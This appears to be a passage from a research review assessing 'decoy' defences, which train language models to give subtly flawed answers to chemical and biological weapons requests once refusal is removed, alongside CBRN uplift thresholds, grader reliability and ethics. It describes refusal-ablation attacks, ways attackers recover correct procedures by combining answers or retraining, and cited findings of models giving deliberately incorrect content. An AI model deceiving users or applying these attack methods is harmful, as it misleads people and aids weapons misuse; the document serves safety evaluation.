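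The two standards are strict about different things. Russinovich uses two gates to limit the loss of ordinary usefulness, one on refusals of harmless requests and one on mathematics. *Acceptance Cards* requires lost accuracy to be reported on the card but does not fail a defence for it, so a defence could in principle earn a full pass while making the model much worse. Russinovich's gates for decoys, however, do not require evidence of mechanism or transfer. The experiments that provide such evidence for decoys mostly used Qwen3-14B, so the other models passed without it.

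### Thresholds that signal danger

A gate can also mark the point at which a model is too dangerous to release unchanged. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* applied such gates to a model that Amazon had not yet released. In that study, 527 people without subject expertise wrote attack plans and 67 experts judged them.

One group of participants had only ordinary internet sources, and a second had the model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. The researchers could measure how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. The experts did not know which plans had involved the model.

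The main criterion, "material uplift", required a statistically significant improvement on at least one measure of plan quality, after correction for the number of measures. The improvement had to be at least a tenth of the measure's scale and appear both in plans written with the model and in revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this criterion.

Other thresholds were less informative. One required experts to rate at least 10% of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction. All four domains exceeded it, with rates from 19% to 69%. The researchers conclude that instruction of this quality is a basic ability of the model and does not distinguish the domains. The threshold applied only to plans written with the model, so, as with the 0.40 gate on gpt-oss-20b, there is no control for judging how much of the result to attribute to the model.

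The researchers based another set of thresholds on historical plots. The test was whether the experts' average estimate of a plan's chance of delivering a weapon was at least as high as the share of known plots that had reached delivery. That share was 55% for chemical plots and 7% for radiological ones. The experts' estimates were 11% for chemical plans and 23% for radiological plans, so only the radiological domain exceeded its threshold. Much of the contrast between the two domains comes from the thresholds. The radiological threshold rests on just 3 successes in 42 plots, but the experts' estimate of 23% is above even the top of the exact 95% interval for that rate, which is about 19.5%.

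Requiring statistical significance makes it harder for a small or noisy study to show that a defence works in *Acceptance Cards*, but in the uplift study it makes it harder to show that the model is dangerous. A small uplift study would therefore tend to clear the model. With 35 to 49 people in each group, the researchers could have missed modest uplift in the three domains that did not meet the criterion. A cautious developer could require evidence that uplift was below the threshold, instead of accepting a lack of evidence that it was above.

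After the first test, the developer retrained the model, updated the separate system that screens its inputs and outputs, and repeated the test under the same framework. The paper reports that the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. Fixing the thresholds in advance was valuable because the developer had an obvious interest in relaxing them once the model exceeded them.

The paper gives no figures for the second test, so readers cannot tell how far below the thresholds the model was or how many people took part. If the test reused the original scenarios, some of the improvement might be specific to them. The developer also made two changes at once, retraining the model and adding a screening system. This may not matter for a model that stays on the company's servers, but the screening system would not protect downloaded weights. The second test is therefore weak evidence that retraining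 alone would be enough.

### What a pass entitles one to say

A pass supports a claim about a particular version of a model under particular conditions. For Qwen3.5-122B, the claim is roughly that, after an accepted refusal ablation, an automatic judge found fatal flaws in 65% of the model's answers to held-out chemical and biological requests, and that the model still refused hazardous requests when it wasn't attacked. The estimated side effects for ordinary users were within the limits, though the true rise in denied harmless requests could be slightly higher than allowed.

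That statement is not a claim that the defence caused the flaws. For this model, the evidence of causation is that the undefended control had fatal flaws in only 7% of its answers.

Passing the gates does not rule out harms that no gate measures. The decoy gates did not limit how often an attacker could recover a correct procedure by combining answers, so Qwen3.5-27B passed despite doing badly on that measure. The gates also counted denied help with harmless requests but did not separately limit wrong answers to those requests, so gpt-oss-20b passed even though the defence made it give more wrong answers about ordinary laboratory protocols.

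Konrad and colleagues say that even fully passing their stricter standard is evidence for one claim about a defence, and does not certify that a model is fit to deploy. A developer would still have to judge whether the gates measured the right things and whether the pass marks were high enough for the danger involved.

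## Whether a flawed answer means less harm

The main gate in the decoy experiments depends on how many answers an automatic judge finds fatally flawed. A high count supports a claim about safety only if the judge is usually right, the flaws keep attackers from getting a working procedure, and the failures are less dangerous than success would have been.

### Compliance, presence and correctness

Most automatic graders of harmful answers measure compliance, meaning whether the model did what the attacker asked. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six commonly used graders and found that they define success differently. HarmBench's classifier checks whether an answer is an example of the harmful behaviour, while JailbreakRadar's judge also counts incomplete or fictionalised help. StrongREJECT ranked second of the six, matching human verdicts on 89.5% of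 400 answers.

A grader can match human judgements of whether a model complied and still miss errors in the answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models respond to harmful requests with subtly incorrect content, for no apparent reason. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) gave 154 such answers to five graders. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and the other four counted between 57.1% and 81.8%. Letting one grader search the web lowered its figure by less than one percentage point.

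Wu's group designed a stricter method that splits an answer into steps, checks each against outside sources and then checks their order. It still accepted 42.2% of the 154 answers. Some of these acceptances may have been correct, because nobody had independently confirmed that all the answers were wrong.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) scores answers on a measure that falls between compliance and correctness. It contains 500 adversarial requests, 180 of which concern CBRNE hazards. For each request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, most of which ask whether it contains a certain kind of detail. A panel of three language models votes on each question, and the score is the percentage of questions that receive a majority of yes votes. On the CBRNE requests, the panel agreed with human graders about 88% of the time.

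That agreement is about whether a detail is present. On a question about whether an answer gives a quantity, a false quantity earns the same credit as a true one. This explains why the decoy defence left the FORTRESS scores of six models unchanged, and why none of the 24 answers lost credit after Russinovich falsified them. The sample is small, but even at the upper end of the 95% interval, only about 14% of such falsifications would lose credit.

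| What the grader measures | Example | Expected score for a good decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance: did the model give a convincing answer? | StrongREJECT | High |
| Presence: does the answer contain certain kinds of detail? | FORTRESS | High |
| Correctness: would the procedure work? | Fatal-flaw rate | Poor |

Knight's group built FORTRESS to test whether a model's safeguards withstand hostile prompts. For that purpose, it is reasonable to measure only whether the model answers, because a model that gives a wrong answer about a chemical weapon has still failed to refuse. Wu and colleagues likewise say that evaluators may want to count any answer to a request about weapons of mass destruction as a failure. But these scores cannot evaluate a defence that assumes the model no longer refuses, because they treat wrong answers the same as correct ones.

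Russinovich scored the attacked models with StrongREJECT's grader, and the scores show how helpful the answers would look to an attacker. In 14 of 16 comparisons across two collections of requests, the defended model's average was within 0.18 of the undefended model's. On the HarmBench requests, an attacker judging by appearances would have preferred the defended Qwen3.5-27B, with its decoys, to the original. The defended model scored 0.99 and the original 0.59, largely because the original still refused 41% of the time.

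### How far to trust the judge

The fatal-flaw rates come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which checks three to seven critical details in each answer and bases its verdict on the weakest. To test it, Russinovich had an expert in CBRN hazards mark 140 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert could not decide on 39 of them. The published rates imply these counts for the other 101:

| | Expert: fatal flaw | Expert: no fatal flaw |
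|---|---|---|
| Judge: fatal flaw | 42 | 7 |
| Judge: no fatal flaw | 21 | 31 |

The expert confirmed 85.7% of the judge's findings of fatal flaws, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers the judge had passed. More answers are therefore wrong than the judge reported, but this does not favour the defence. The judge passed far more answers from undefended models, so correcting its mistakes raises their error rates the most.

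If f is the share of answers that the judge calls fatally flawed, the share the expert would be expected to find is

e = 0.857f + 0.404(1 − f) = 0.404 + 0.453f

Any difference between a defended and an undefended model therefore shrinks to about 45% of its original size. For Qwen3-14B, the defended model's rate falls from 89.9% to about 81%, while the undefended model's rate rises from 18.6% to about 49%, so the gain from the defence drops from 71 percentage points to 32.

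This correction weakens the argument about wasted effort. If attackers must try answers until they find one without a fatal flaw, the judge's figures imply that the defence multiplies the average number of attempts by eight. The corrected figures imply a factor of less than three, because the undefended model was already wrong about half the time.

The correction assumes that the judge's verdicts are equally reliable for both models, which may not be true. The judge missed 17 of the 22 fatal flaws that the expert found in undefended answers, compared with 6 of the 39 in defended answers. Some difference is expected, because the judge passes most undefended answers and so has more opportunities to miss a flaw in them. But if the judge is also more lenient towards undefended answers, the true gain is less than half of the original estimate.

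In a blinded comparison that did not rely on the judge, the expert reviewed paired answers from the defended and undefended Qwen3-14B. The expert found a fatal flaw only in the defended model's answer in 22 pairs, and only in the undefended model's answer in 6. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the defence had no effect (p = 0.004). However, the result was no longer statistically significant when Russinovich counted only the answers the expert had seen first (p = 0.28). The comparison supports the claim that the defence adds errors to this model's answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

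Other automatic judges also tended to be stricter. GPT-5.5 confirmed 78 of GPT-4.1's 85 fatal verdicts and was the harsher judge in 42 of their 49 disagreements. Russinovich also tried judges from Anthropic's Claude Opus family, but they refused to assess so many answers that neither attempt reached the required 80% coverage. The two judges that reached it are both from OpenAI and may share blind spots.

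*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias when measuring how useful harmful answers would be in practice. Its judge ranked answers in roughly the same order as three experts, but scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The paper therefore uses the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Even the ranking is reliable only if the bias is about the same for every model, and that assumption is in doubt for the decoys.

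Jin's group could also check whether the experts agreed with one another, which is impossible with a single expert. If several experts marked the same decoys, their marks would show how much of the disagreement with the judge came from one person's strictness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, asks developers to state how many people graded the answers, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited.

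### What the attacker has

Judging single answers, even perfectly, would not show how much protection the defence gives, because an attacker can ask again. On the defended Qwen3-14B, choosing among four answers to the same request did not help the attacker much. Russinovich tried methods of choosing that used no outside knowledge, and none found an answer free of fatal flaws for more than 18% of requests, compared with 78% to 98% on the undefended model.

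Combining answers worked better than choosing one. The table shows how often 64 answers to the same request yielded a procedure with every checked detail correct. It also shows how many of the combined procedures the attacker would have trusted because the answers agreed strongly enough.

| Defended model | Fully correct procedures, out of 24 requests | Procedures the attacker would trust | Trusted procedures that were correct |
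|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 (8.3%) | 1 | 1 |
| gemma-4-31B | 6 (25%) | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 15 (62.5%) | 13 | 13 |

The undefended Qwen3-14B gave a correct procedure for 18 of the 24 requests, so the defence made a large difference on this model. With so few requests, though, the 95% interval for the defended model's 8.3% extends to about 21%. In a larger test of 74 requests, the attacker would have trusted 15 procedures from the defended Qwen3-14B, and ten of them contained a false detail. Agreement between answers had become a poor guide to the truth because the model often repeated the same falsehood.

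On Qwen3.5-27B, agreement was still an excellent guide to which procedures were correct, so an attacker could also recognise many of the correct ones. This mainly took extra computing time, which costs far less than failed laboratory work.

All of these recovery rates may be too low. The test compares each detail with one reference procedure, so it can mark a valid alternative as a failure. An audit of undefended models found that about 40% of the details marked as missing belonged to coherent alternatives. For Qwen3.5-122B, the measure passed the automatic check but failed a blinded human check, so Russinovich treats that model's recovery rate of 37.5% as exploratory.

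Some attackers can check details, for example by looking them up. Russinovich modelled an attacker who can confirm or reject a value in the model's answer but cannot supply the right one. Using 64 answers from the defended Qwen3-14B, an attacker who could not check any details would obtain and accept a correct procedure for about 4% of requests. This rose to 16% when the attacker could check half of the details and to 42% when they could check them all. Checking could not help more because the right value was sometimes missing from all 64 answers, as it was for 20 of the 100 details examined.

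Detecting wrong answers has a similar limit. An attacker with labelled examples and access to the model's activations could filter out flawed answers, but only by discarding about seven in every eight answers. The filter did not add correct details that were missing from the answers it kept.

Outside information can supply those details, and it largely undid the defence when Russinovich retrained the attacked Qwen3-14B on another model's answers. The attacker was still somewhat worse off, since 6.8% of answers were fully usable, compared with 15.4% for an undefended original. Part of this remaining protection came from the retraining, which damaged the model and which an undefended original would not have needed. The test covered only one model and one source of information.

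### When a wrong answer is dangerous

A procedure with a fatal flaw fails as written, but the failure may injure the person following it, as well as neighbours or emergency workers. The training recipe allows the falsified detail to be one that matters for safety.

Russinovich audited 448 answers from attacked models to see whether they could increase the hazard. Of the defended models' answers, 6.9% were potentially hazard-increasing, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Of 1,408 prepared decoys used in training, 8.8% were judged potentially hazard-increasing, with rates for individual models between 5.8% and 11.9%.

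These figures compare one kind of mistake with another and leave out the danger from an undefended model's correct answers, which could help someone build a working weapon. A defended model could therefore produce more hazardous errors and still reduce the total harm. Whether it does depends on how likely the attacker was to succeed with correct instructions, how many people a successful attack would hurt, and how often a failed attempt would cause an accident. None of the experiments measured these factors.

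The ethical objection remains even if total harm falls, because the risk may move to people who did nothing wrong. Some people use copies with refusal removed for harmless purposes, perhaps because the original refused too much. Harmless requests can also get false answers. After refusal ablation, the defended versions of seven models answered harmless questions about laboratory protocols correctly 2.9 percentage points less often, on average, than the undefended versions. On gpt-oss-20b, the drop was 9.8 points, and specific wrong answers became 6.2 points more common. A student who asked such a copy for help could follow a false instruction.

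A developer also bears a different responsibility for these errors than for ordinary mistakes, because the developer deliberately trained the model to give misleading answers confidently.

Russinovich replies that tools for removing refusal are already public, so models stripped of it will exist with or without the defence, and decoys are intended to make those models' dangerous answers less reliable. Russinovich accepts that this benefit must be weighed against the added hazards, does not claim to have shown that models can falsify answers safely, and says that a release would need stronger independent supervision of the decoys.

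One proposed safeguard is to screen out hazardous decoys during training, because preference training otherwise rewards any flaw that makes a procedure fail, even if the failure is dangerous. Russinovich used such a screen while training Qwen3.5-122B, but assessed most of the other models only after training and did not screen Qwen3.8-27B at all. The screen also depends on a judge foreseeing accidents, which may be harder than noticing that a procedure will not work.

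Another safeguard is for the developer to warn users about the decoys in the model's documentation and attach a signal of the model's origin. But whoever uploads an altered copy can leave the warning out, so it may not reach the people who need it most.

During the research, Russinovich withheld the decoys, the attacked and defended models, and the elicited procedures. False answers can contain much correct information around the falsified detail, so publishing them could help an attacker. Withholding them protects the public during the study but would not protect users after a release.

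None of the pass marks in the study limited how many decoys could be hazardous. A developer could add such a limit, and *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025), which describes decoys that run outside the model, offers a partial precedent. Its designers score whether a reply could directly help someone carry out a harmful act, and prefer replies that lack the necessary details. A limit for decoys in the weights would also have to cover replies that could cause an accident if followed. Making decoys safe may conflict with making them convincing, because the safest answers, which are vague or obviously useless, are also the easiest to recognise as decoys.

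### What a study of real uplift would add

All of the results so far concern text. To find out whether decoys reduce uplift, researchers would have to observe people trying to use the answers. They could assign participants at random to ordinary sources, an undefended model with refusal removed, or a defended model after the same attack. If p₀, p_U and p_D are the shares who complete a task in each group, the reduction in uplift is

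(p_U − p₀) − (p_D − p₀) = p_U − p_D

The group with ordinary sources is still necessary. If the undefended model gives no uplift on a task, a defence has nothing to remove.

Flawed answers may mean less harm in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that stood in for producing a virus. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without. Good results on computer-based tasks may therefore not carry over to the laboratory.

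The laboratory trial also offers indirect evidence for the idea behind decoys. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and concluded that the models' frequent wrong advice was one of the obstacles they faced. If accidental errors can hold novices back, deliberate ones might too. However, the trial did not vary the accuracy of the advice, so it cannot show how much difference the errors made. The same analysis found that newer models give more accurate advice, so a defence would have more uplift to remove.

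A trial of decoys could show whether people notice false details, check them against other sources, or give up after a failure. It could also record how much time and material they waste and whether they have accidents. Including some participants with relevant training would test the assumption that the attacker cannot recognise a wrong answer. Giving some of them a second, undefended model would test the defence where the computer experiments found it weakest.

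Such a trial would have to use harmless tasks, which a normal model does not refuse and the existing decoys do not cover. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) dealt with a similar difficulty by training models to refuse questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. Researchers could likewise train a model to refuse a harmless laboratory task and then train decoys for that task. Success would support the general idea, though decoys about real weapons might be easier or harder to detect.

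The trial would also have to be large. If 10% of people completed a task with the undefended model and 5% with the defended one, researchers would need about 435 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues had about 77 in each group. Easier tasks or measures of partial progress would require fewer people, but would be weaker evidence of whether someone could finish the whole procedure.
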